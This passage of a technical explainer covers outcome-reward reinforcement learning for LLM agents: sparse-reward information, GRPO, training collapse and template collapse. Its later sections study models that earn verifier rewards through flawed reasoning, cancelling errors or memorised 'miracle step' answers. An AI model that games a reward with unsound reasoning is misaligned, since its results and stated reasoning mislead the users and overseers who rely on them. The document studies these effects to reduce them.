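If the gap stays at 10 points, this comparison needs the same number of episodes however long they are, but longer episodes tend to shrink the gap. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that the final score after a correct action still depends on every later action, and that one wrong move can turn a likely success into a failure. Suppose the invoice repair is the start of a larger job, with 45 more turns that each have a 2% chance of ruining the result. The agent then succeeds about 24% of the time without the detour and 20% with it. Detecting that gap takes about 850 episodes of each kind, more than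 four times as many as before. The derivation of the noise assumed that the decisive turn's effect stays fixed, so when later mistakes shrink that effect, they add to the difficulty the noise already causes.

### When nearly every attempt gets the same score

A pass-or-fail score can carry very little information. If a share p of episodes succeeds, the average information in one score, measured in bits, is:

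−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward carries the most information, 1 bit, when the agent's chance of success is 50%. When that chance is 1%, the reward carries about 0.08 bits on average, because an observer learns almost nothing from a failure they already expected. Even 1 bit averages only 0.02 bits per turn over a 50-turn episode. A score with partial credit can carry more than 1 bit.

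Rare successes are also a problem for GRPO because a group whose scores are all the same provides no learning signal. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, all 16 episodes in a group fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. With groups of 64, the probability is still about 53%. Very easy tasks have the same problem, since at a 99% success rate all 16 episodes succeed about 85% of the time.

Long tasks can push an agent into this range quickly. Suppose a task succeeds only if every turn goes right, and each turn goes right 95% of the time.

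| Turns | Success rate | Information per score | Chance that all 16 episodes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.97 bits | almost 0 |
| 25 | 28% | 0.85 bits | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.39 bits | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.05 bits | 91% |

The agent is equally competent at every turn in all four rows, but in the last row it has almost no successes to learn from.

Real agents often do better than this because they can recover from mistakes, as the invoice agent does when it restores a deleted file. If each turn goes right 99% of the time instead of 95%, the success rate over 50 turns also rises from 8% to about 61%. Sparse scores therefore work worst at the start of training, when the agent makes the most mistakes, which is one reason to let a model imitate worked examples first.

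A rare result can be due to chance, so it isn't always informative. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* that when an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, a failure is probably a random slip, but when it succeeds only 25% of the time, a success shows a real advance. GRPO gives these two results advantages of equal size, −1.73 and +1.73. Fang and colleagues weaken the penalty for the failure and strengthen the reward for the success, and performance fell when they removed this adjustment from their method. Their argument fits an agent that has just found a better approach, but the stronger reward also goes to lucky successes.

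### Whether a better algorithm could learn as much from the final score

The noise from routine turns and the wasted groups come from particular training algorithms, and a different algorithm might learn more from the same scores. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed in 2018 for tasks with delayed rewards, trains a network to predict the final score from the steps so far. It then gives each step the change in that prediction as its reward. This resembles using a value model, except that RUDDER moves the reward itself to earlier steps, so the learner doesn't have to look as far ahead. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to search agents.

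Theorists have asked how many episodes such a reconstruction needs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. They then prove that, for any policy π, the error in its estimated performance is at most on the order of:

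H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded episodes, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes the action in that state to how often the policy that produced the recordings did. C is large if π often takes an action that rarely appears in the recordings.

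The theorem holds, surprisingly, even though a wrong reward function can overestimate one half of an episode and underestimate the other, so that the mistakes cancel. These mistakes show up in other episodes because many different episodes pass through the same state. If what happens next depends only on that state, the first half of one episode can occur with the second half of another, and the mistakes do not cancel in every combination.

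The result also avoids the much larger ratio used in earlier analyses that required coverage of whole episodes. Suppose π always takes the same one of two actions, the recorded policy picked between them at random, and the choice doesn't affect which state comes next. The coverage ratio for each state and action is then only 2. But over a whole 50-step episode, π's sequence of actions is 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times more likely under π than under the recorded policy.

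Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in H, the number of steps in an episode. Those factors can be large. The upper bound on the number of episodes needed for a given error grows with H³, so going from 5 steps to 50 could multiply that number by 1,000, though the actual increase may be smaller.

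The comparison also concerns step rewards that add up to the total, as they would if the invoice agent earned half a point for opening the tax file and half for passing the tests, but saw only the total. When only the outcome is rewarded, every step reward before the last turn is zero, so revealing the step rewards would add nothing. Useful process feedback has to convey something else, such as how much an action changed the chance of success. Jia and colleagues show that this quantity, the advantage under any chosen policy, can replace the original reward without changing which policy is best. A learner can estimate the advantage from outcomes by repeatedly restarting the task partway through and finishing it, though this requires many more runs.

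*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where learning from total rewards is exponentially worse than learning from rewards for each step. An agent that has to collect its own data picks one of a huge number of directions in a space with d dimensions, and a single hidden direction is best. The episode has only two steps. The first step's reward is higher the closer the chosen direction is to the hidden one, so an agent that sees this reward can tell whether it is getting closer. For every wrong direction, the second step's reward falls by as much as the first rises, which keeps the total at two-thirds. The total is higher only for the right direction.

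An agent that sees the reward for each step can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows roughly with d², where d is the number of dimensions. If it sees only the total, the clues in the step rewards cancel out, and it has to try directions until it finds the right one, which takes a number of episodes exponential in d. The example doesn't show that long episodes are exponentially hard, because its episodes never have more than two steps and the exponential growth comes from the number of dimensions.

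The two theorems are compatible because the coverage term C already reflects the difficulty of the search. If recorded episodes are spread evenly over N directions, the best policy takes its one direction N times as often as the recordings do, so C is N. N grows exponentially with d, and so does the bound that Jia and colleagues prove. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns from totals in a polynomial number of episodes, provided that a similar measure of coverage is small and the learner's candidate functions are rich enough. Final scores can therefore be enough to evaluate behaviour already in the data but still be a poor guide to behaviour the agent has not yet found.

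An agent trained with GRPO has to find its own successes, so it is more like the agent in the second theorem. The first theorem is also less useful for language models, because its advantage over earlier analyses depends on many episodes passing through the same state. If the state is the full text of the history, two episodes almost never share a state after the first few words, and covering states becomes as hard as covering whole episodes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training on preferences between pairs of answers. An algorithm could do better if it detected when two differently worded histories had left the invoice agent with the same files, but GRPO doesn't check for this.

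## Collapse during training: repeated phrases and reasoning that ignores the task

Noisy updates slow training. In several experiments with small models, scores also rose for a while and then fell. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues found that the agent's reasoning narrowed to a few stock sentences in the process. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can also stay varied but stop depending on the task. Both studies attribute much of the collapse to scores that give the model too little to learn from. But many of their experiments used Sokoban, which gives rewards during the task, and changes to the algorithm delayed or prevented collapse without any change to the reward.

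### The Echo Trap

*RAGEN* used small versions of Qwen, an openly available model family, with half a billion parameters for Bandit, Sokoban and FrozenLake and three billion for WebShop. Training lasted up to 200 steps, each with a new batch of episodes.

In Bandit, the agent picks one of two gambling machines, with names such as Dragon and Phoenix, and has to guess from the names which pays more. Before training, the model offered a range of theories. One reasoning trace linked Dragon with patience and strength, and Phoenix with speed and creativity. After 150 training steps, the traces were close variants of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason for the choice.

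Wang and colleagues call this narrowing the Echo Trap. In their account, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a reward, so the model produces more of it and the next batch of episodes contains fewer alternatives. A phrase or a harmless detour can become entrenched this way because it happened to come before a reward.

Researchers watched for early signs of collapse by tracking the mean reward, the entropy of the model's output, the spread of scores among attempts at the same task, and the gradient norm, which is the size of the update computed from a batch.

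| Environment | Spread of scores (PPO) | Mean reward (PPO) | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

The spread gave 50 steps' warning of collapse in FrozenLake but none in Sokoban. After the gradient spikes, recovery was unlikely in all three environments because even a small change to the weights could drastically change the model's behaviour.

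The Bandit figures are harder to read as a warning, because the mean reward kept rising for about 50 steps after the spread reached its lowest point. The safe machine always pays 0.15, while the risky one pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Always picking the safe machine gives rewards with no spread, while always picking the risky one gives a higher mean reward and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Wang and colleagues describe agents that first settle on the safe machine and later move to the risky one. That switch could produce the dip in the spread even if the agents' reasoning did not narrow.

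Entropy declined steadily in a healthy GRPO run on FrozenLake, but it rose quickly or fluctuated when GRPO training collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban.

### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning traces also became shorter. In Sokoban, the average length fell from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 steps and 90 after 200. Wang and colleagues presume that sparse, delayed rewards are responsible, because such rewards often fail to distinguish coherent reasoning from successful trial and error.

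Their own results fit this explanation poorly. Traces in Bandit shrank by about as much, from 66 tokens to 18, although a Bandit episode has only one turn and the reward follows immediately. And the reward in Sokoban is not sparse. The agent gets +1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for each box it pushes off one, +10 for finishing the puzzle and −0.1 for every action. Training adds these up, so with GRPO every turn still gets the same credit, but the total depends on the route as well as the result. Of the two multi-turn grid games, only FrozenLake pays nothing until the agent reaches the goal. (All the environments also deduct 0.1 for a badly formatted response.)

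A simpler explanation is that the reasoning didn't help much. Models trained on Sokoban without reasoning solved 20.7% of puzzles, against 21.5% for models that reasoned first. When the puzzles used unfamiliar symbols, the models without reasoning did better, at 26.2% against 18.8%. If a long trace earns no extra reward, the reward doesn't favor keeping it, and averaging over tokens reinforces each token of a short success more strongly than each token of a long one. Outcome-only reward doesn't always shorten reasoning, though. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also learned from the final answer, but its traces grew longer on mathematics problems, where more reasoning presumably helped.

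Reasoning did help in Bandit. When the researchers renamed the machines after training, models that reasoned picked the better one every time, against 81% for models that didn't. When the names pointed to the wrong machine, models that reasoned picked the better one 68% of the time, against 56% for those that didn't. Reasoning traces also stayed longer in that version, at 31 tokens after 200 steps.

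Some successful episodes contained plainly false reasoning. In one Sokoban puzzle, the agent wrote that it had reached the target and now had to push it, although targets don't move. On the next turn, it planned to push a box left, when the only box had to go right. It solved the puzzle on the third turn, so the update could reinforce the false sentences along with the useful moves. In FrozenLake, where the ice can carry the agent sideways, a larger model gave a poor command and reached the goal anyway. The study doesn't count how often such episodes occur.

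### Varied reasoning that could belong to any task

A developer who watches entropy would notice an agent repeating one sentence, but can miss a failure that *RAGEN-2* describes, in which the agent's wording varies but its reasoning ignores the task. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. For example, the invoice agent might write "I should read the relevant code closely before changing it" in one episode and "Let me find the root cause first" in the next, though either sentence would suit any bug.

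They separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is everything in the model's context before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all tasks. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the task is fixed. Their difference, the mutual information I(X; Z), measures how much information the reasoning contains about the task.

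Suppose an agent works on 64 bugs and has eight equally likely traces for each. If every bug has its own eight traces, there are 512 in all, and the total variety is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Three bits are variety within a bug, and the other six are the mutual information between bug and trace, which identifies the bug the agent was working on. If the agent instead uses the same eight traces for every bug, the total falls to three bits, all within a bug, and the mutual information is zero. A monitor that measures only variety within a task would show three bits in both cases.

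Reasoning can also be specific to the task but rigid, so that the agent writes the same trace every time it gets a given bug. If both quantities are low, the agent writes the same thing whatever the task, as in the Echo Trap.

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it with a matching test. The test calculates how probable the model would be to produce a given reasoning trace under each task in the batch. The match is correct if the probability is highest under the task that produced the trace. With 64 tasks, guessing would succeed 1.56% of the time, so accuracy near that level means the traces carry almost no information about the task. A second version measures how much more probable the trace is under its own task than on average across all the tasks. Both versions use data that training has already collected and need no extra model.

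The test can't show that the reasoning is correct or that the agent acted on it. A trace that names the tax file but misunderstands it would still be easy to match to its task. "Run the tests first" is good advice for nearly any bug, but it would be hard to match.

The main experiments trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters on tasks including Sokoban, FrozenLake and mathematics problems, for up to 400 steps. Without intervention, matching accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while variety within each task stayed high. Wang and colleagues then compared runs that differed in how strongly they regularised the model and how they selected tasks. The rank correlation between final performance and the best measure of mutual information was +0.39. For measures of entropy it was between −0.11 and −0.14. (A rank correlation is +1 when two measures put all the runs in the same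 order, and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

This supports mutual information as a better monitor than entropy, but a correlation of +0.39 is modest and accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranking. Some of the correlation may also arise because task selection improves both correlated quantities separately.

### How similar scores could erase the task

Groups whose scores are all the same teach the agent nothing about the task. *RAGEN-2* argues that they can still do damage, because the reward isn't the only thing driving the update. Developers usually add regularisation terms, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for entropy. For each task, the total update is then:

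g_total = g_task + g_reg

The task gradient, g_task, comes from differences in score between episodes. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on its size:

‖g_task‖ ≤ √Var(R) · U

Var(R) is the variance of the scores on that task, and U is the typical size of a single episode's push before it is multiplied by the advantage. With pass-or-fail scores, the square root of the variance is 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time, so the limit is about five times lower in the second case.

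Suppose the task gradient is nine times as large as the regularisation gradient, so that regularisation makes up 10% of their combined size. If the task gradient shrinks to a fifth of its size, regularisation's share rises to 36%. If every episode scores the same, the task gradient is zero and regularisation makes up the whole update. According to this argument, when this happens on many tasks, the model learns to satisfy regularisation terms that don't depend on the task, and its reasoning drifts towards text that would suit all of them.

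To check this, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by the variance of their scores. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation gradient was about the same in every group. They then ran a more direct test in Sokoban, training four models, each on only a quarter of the tasks at every step.

| Tasks used for training | Success rate | Measure of mutual information |
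|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The researchers chose which tasks each model learned from, so this is good evidence that similar scores weaken both performance and the link between reasoning and task. It doesn't show that regularisation causes the weaker link.

The argument is weaker where it blames the entropy bonus and the drift penalty for the loss of mutual information between task and reasoning. An entropy bonus could plausibly reduce it, because the bonus rewards varied wording whatever the task is. If the bonus adds two bits of variety within each task but only one bit overall, the mutual information falls by one bit. But the drift penalty compares the current model with the starting model on the same task. If the starting model mentions tax when it is given a tax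 bug, the penalty pulls the agent back towards mentioning tax. Wang and colleagues prove in an appendix that a model kept close to its starting point also keeps nearly the same mutual information. In the runs reported there, mutual information stayed stable with entropy regularisation or a drift penalty but fell sharply in the baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, they find that adjusting either term mostly changes entropy and has little effect on mutual information. Neither finding would be expected if these terms were the main cause.

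The mathematics also needs an adjustment for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. This scales small differences in score back up, so they don't produce a small task gradient. The danger is that it also magnifies differences due to luck, such as a slip on the ice in FrozenLake. The appendix shows that this noise grows in proportion to 1/Var(R). The result doesn't apply if a fixed test suite always gives the same code the same score, because the scoring itself then adds no such noise.

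### Training only on tasks with mixed results

If similar scores are the problem, a developer can skip the tasks that produce them. Both studies tried this by running several attempts at each task and updating the model only on the tasks whose scores varied most.

In *RAGEN*, PPO training on FrozenLake stayed stable for about 100 steps when it used all the tasks. Keeping only the 75% of tasks whose scores varied most extended this to 140 steps, and keeping only 50% prevented collapse during the experiment. This filtering helped GRPO less, and it made little difference in WebShop, where scores already varied widely.

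These agents were still poor at Sokoban even when training did not collapse. The stabilised method, which combined filtering with other changes, reached a success rate of 20.3%, while a model that imitated solutions found by a search program reached 74.6%. On FrozenLake the two were close, at 21.8% and 23%.

*RAGEN-2* lets the number of tasks vary, keeping the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. With PPO and the three-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. It barely changed results on two mathematical tasks where the model already scored above 90%. Filtering improved the average over tasks in all 11 combinations of algorithm, model and type of input, but some individual results got worse. With GRPO, for example, success in FrozenLake fell by 3 points.

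The size of the benefit from filtering is uncertain. With eight tasks per batch and 16 attempts at each, the same model's success rate in Sokoban varies across the paper's comparisons from 12.9% to 17% without filtering, and from 23.6% to 38% with the usual 90% filter. With 32 tasks and four attempts at each, filtering raised it only from 24.2% to 27.4%. An improvement of two or three points on another task could easily be due to chance.

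One set of Sokoban runs also makes it less clear how filtering helps. A run counted as collapsed if its success rate ever fell below 1%.

| Which tasks training kept | Best success rate | Matching accuracy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 17% | 54% | Yes |
| Those holding 90% of the score variance | 38% | 84% | No |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 36% | No |
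| Those selected by response length | 16% | 91% | Yes |

Both filters based on score variance prevented collapse, but the one that produced the better agent had the lowest matching accuracy in the table. Selecting tasks by response length gave the highest matching accuracy but the worst agent. A close link between reasoning and task is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful run. Filtering by variance clearly helps in Sokoban, but it may help mainly by removing useless updates, and the closer link between reasoning and task may be a frequent side effect.

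### Other causes of collapse

These experiments leave open how much of the collapse is due to outcome-only reward. Most of the tests of cause in *RAGEN-2* used Sokoban, which also gives rewards along the way. Of the multi-turn environments in *RAGEN-2*, FrozenLake comes closest to outcome-only reward, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The clearest examples of repeated phrases in *RAGEN* came from Bandit, which has only one turn. Bandit's reward depends only on the agent's choice, so it could let empty reasoning survive, but results from Bandit can't show that delaying reward across many turns causes collapse.

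Xu and colleagues provide a better test in *EPO*, because their agents received only a final score of 0 or 1. Their method raised PPO's average success on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld from 38.4% to 96.8%. With the same model and reward, GRPO averaged 81.6% without the method and 83.8% with it. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they used a smaller model, and standard PPO outperformed standard GRPO, 72.3% to 63.3%. The reward alone can't explain these differences.

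Xu and colleagues argue that the problem comes from rewarding only the final score while using the same weights for every turn. An agent may need to explore at the start of an episode and act decisively at the end, but any update that makes it explore more early on also affects its later turns. To test this, they gave early turns a larger entropy bonus than late ones. In one comparison, entropy on both early and late turns hardly differed from a run with a uniform bonus, which supports their argument. Elsewhere they report that the same schedule made entropy on late turns drop too quickly, which suggests that the weights allow some separate control.

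Their remedy adds an entropy bonus, plus a penalty when a token's entropy is too far above or below the average from earlier in training. Success in ScienceWorld levelled off at 50–60% with the bonus alone and reached 80–100% with both. Steady entropy helped these agents succeed, but the experiment didn't test whether their reasoning depended on the task, so the result doesn't contradict *RAGEN-2*, which warns against relying on entropy.

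Stale data can also destabilise training. Updates are designed for episodes from roughly the current policy, but each update changes the policy, so a reused batch becomes increasingly out of date. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues compared using each batch for one update with using it for five or ten. Using it for only one led to faster learning and better results on related tasks.

Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model and, separately, raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets the policy move further towards actions that scored well. Each change raised the best success rate and delayed collapse under PPO. In the appendix of *RAGEN-2*, however, the drift penalty seemed to keep reasoning tied to the task, so a setting that delays one kind of collapse may worsen another.

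Even fresh episodes can come from a slightly different policy than the one the training program assumes. Developers often use one program to generate episodes quickly and another to update the model, and rounding can make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. *RAGEN-2* cites two papers on this mismatch. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a different 16-bit number format, while Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the mismatch as an optimisation problem and propose a schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *RAGEN* used separate software for generating episodes and for training, so its runs could have had the same problem.

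A long episode with one final score may make all of this worse, because its updates are already noisy. If noisy updates can lead to collapse, as *The Optimal Token Baseline* argues, outcome-only reward makes training more fragile, and stale data, a poor value model or badly chosen limits can then make it collapse. None of these three studies ran the experiment needed to separate these causes, which would keep the tasks, model and algorithm fixed and track collapse while comparing a single final score with feedback on each turn.

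### Whether larger models collapse

The evidence for collapse comes from small models. *RAGEN* and *EPO* trained models of up to seven billion parameters, and *RAGEN-2* trained models of up to 14 billion. Within this range, larger models did better without filtering. In Sokoban, the best success rate without it was 3.3% for the model with half a billion parameters and 42.4% for the one with seven billion. Filtering added 22.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger one. It also added 4.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, so uninformative tasks still reduced performance at that size, but the gain from filtering doesn't measure template collapse.

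Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning became shorter in eight training runs, including some with seven-billion-parameter models on spatial tasks. They take this as a sign of template collapse. However, one of the eight was a Sokoban run with filtering, the method they found best at keeping reasoning tied to the task, so shorter reasoning may just leave out words the agent didn't need.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero was far larger, and its scores rose throughout the training that DeepSeek reported. It wrote single answers to problems with checkable solutions, which should make template collapse harder to sustain. A model that has to work out a sum in its reasoning can't write the same generic text for every sum and still get the answers right. But an agent that can choose its next move without reasoning can maintain its score even when its reasoning no longer affects its moves.

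## Right results reached by wrong reasoning

Even when training stays stable, a model can learn to reach right results through bad reasoning, because a verifier that checks only the result gives the same score to sound and unsound attempts that both get it right. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people or other models can check a written solution line by line. This evidence suggests that training on results tends to remove reasoning that usually fails, but not shortcuts that usually work.

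### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a model makes four attempts to find the total price of four pens at $3 each and two notebooks at $5 each. The right answer is $22.

| Attempt | Reasoning | Answer | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12, 2 × 5 = 10, 12 + 10 = 22 | 22 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 14, 2 × 5 = 8, 14 + 8 = 22 | 22 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | "It should come to about 22" | 22 | 1 | +0.58 |
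| D | 4 × 3 = 12, 2 × 5 = 10, 12 + 10 = 21 | 21 | 0 | −1.73 |

In attempt B, the first product is 2 too high and the second is 2 too low, so the total comes out right. The update makes "4 × 3 = 14" more likely and "4 × 3 = 12" less likely, because the penalty from attempt D is three times as large as the credit from attempt A. According to *FaithRL* (2026), rewarding only correct answers encourages flawed reasoning that happens to succeed and discourages sound reasoning with a mistake at the end.

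Over many problems, these errors should partly average out, as errors about individual turns do. How much they average out depends on how often bad reasoning succeeds.

### An early comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. For the outcome-based version, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on the ones with the right final answer. They repeated this for up to five rounds. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people.

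Human raters then checked every step in 200 solutions per model, all of which had the right final answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Selecting by final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating, then selecting by final answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the one selected by final answer reached almost twice as many of its right answers through flawed reasoning. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% for that model and 4.8% for the other if a flaw counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

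The study doesn't show that selecting by final answer made reasoning worse. Uesato and colleagues did not measure flawed reasoning in the model before training, so the gap could arise because the other model never learned the good habits in human solutions. In the third row, which is a better test of harm, selection after imitation raised the share of flawed reasoning only from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

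Some of the flaws had no effect on the answer. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right total for two days.

Uesato and colleagues also used final-answer labels in a way that improved reasoning. They trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because recognising a valid step is easier than working out the answer. When they selected training solutions by this model's score instead of by the final answer, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (In both cases, the scoring model also chose among the 96 solutions at test time.) They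 warn that this may not carry over to subjects where wrong steps more often lead to right answers. A later section covers models that grade steps.

### Flawed successes during training

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in GRPO training in their paper *FAPO*. They call a solution a flawed positive if its final answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. They used another model to judge each solution from three openly available models before any further training. By its judgments, flawed positives made up 20–40% of the solutions with correct final answers.

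They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, by rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

When training treated correct answers reached by flawed reasoning as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but became more accurate later. Ding and colleagues conclude that such answers help early on, when the model can rarely produce a fully correct solution, and do harm once it can.

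FAPO gives a sound success +1, a flawed success 0 and a failure −1. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, so training treats flawed successes differently as the model improves. In a group with one sound success, two flawed ones and five failures, the average is −0.5, so training encourages the flawed successes. With five sound successes, two flawed ones and one failure, the average is +0.5, so training discourages them.

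With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method had these effects:

| Test | Accuracy, final answer only | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, final answer only | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Flawed successes were far more common on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, than on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. FAPO also reduced them least on GPQA-Diamond. People who checked 20 correct solutions per test from each model found the same pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, 10 of the 20 were flawed without FAPO's penalty and 7 with it.

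### Right answers without a derivation

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model with PPO, giving it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They had four annotators look for flaws in the model's solutions to competition problems where it had reached the right answer.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
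|---|---|---|
| Skipping a condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, and declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
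| Error that doesn't matter | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these are gaps in rigour more than false reasoning. A person who tests three cases and guesses the rule has learned something about the problem. A miracle step is harder to defend, because nothing in the text before it supports the answer.

To find out where such answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model memorized many answers during pretraining, though they acknowledge that the link to memory is only a correlation. Pure guessing is a poor explanation, because the model did about as well on problems whose answers could be formulas or functions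 as on problems with whole-number answers.

They then trained the same starting model with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model used the scheme to score whole solutions from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 in the evaluation. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

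On AIME 2024, the model trained on answers alone found the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts for about 58% of problems. That figure means little, because guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would reach about 64%. When only sound solutions are counted, the model's score falls to 26.7%, compared with 62.6% for the model trained with the marking schemes.

The experiment is good evidence that the marking schemes reduced flawed reasoning, but it doesn't show that training on answers had increased flawed reasoning, because it compares two trained models. Some of the gain may also come from Gemini's ability, since Gemini produced both the marking schemes and the scores used to train the smaller model. Gemini also judged the final solutions, although people who checked its judgements found that it didn't favour the model trained with marking schemes.

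Stronger models of the time made such errors too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which their own model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was also flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were chosen.

### Why sound reasoning should win on average

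Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers does favour correct reasoning, because correct reasoning succeeds more often. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, β the chance when it is not, and p the share of attempts with correct reasoning. The average score is then pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are:

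correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so on average training makes correct reasoning more likely, even if the verifier doesn't check the reasoning.

The mathematics is right, but it describes incorrect reasoning as a whole. Suppose a model approaches a problem in three ways:

| Approach | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average advantage |
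|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 30% | 90% | +0.8 |
| Careless derivation | 50% | 10% | −0.8 |
| Remembered answer with an invented derivation | 20% | 90% | +0.8 |

The two unsound approaches together succeed 33% of the time, well below the sound approach's 90%, so the assumption holds and unsound reasoning gets a negative advantage on average. But training reinforces the invented derivation as strongly as the sound one. If training eventually eliminates the careless approach and leaves the other two in the same proportion, accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, while the share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning only falls from 46% to 40%. A similar effect could explain why Ding and colleagues saw accuracy rise while the flawed share hardly changed.

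Wen and colleagues acknowledge that habits from a model's earlier training can lead to right answers by coincidence, and that further training may then reinforce those habits. Their argument about correct reasoning also applies to any other feature that goes along with success. They replace "correct" with "long" in that argument to explain why R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer.

To test the theory, they needed a measure that takes reasoning into account. The usual one, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one attempt to have both the right answer and correct reasoning. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.) If a model makes G attempts and D of them meet both conditions, the estimate is:

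CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. If 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer, but only one of them also has correct reasoning, then Pass@3 is 83% and CoT-Pass@3 is 30%.

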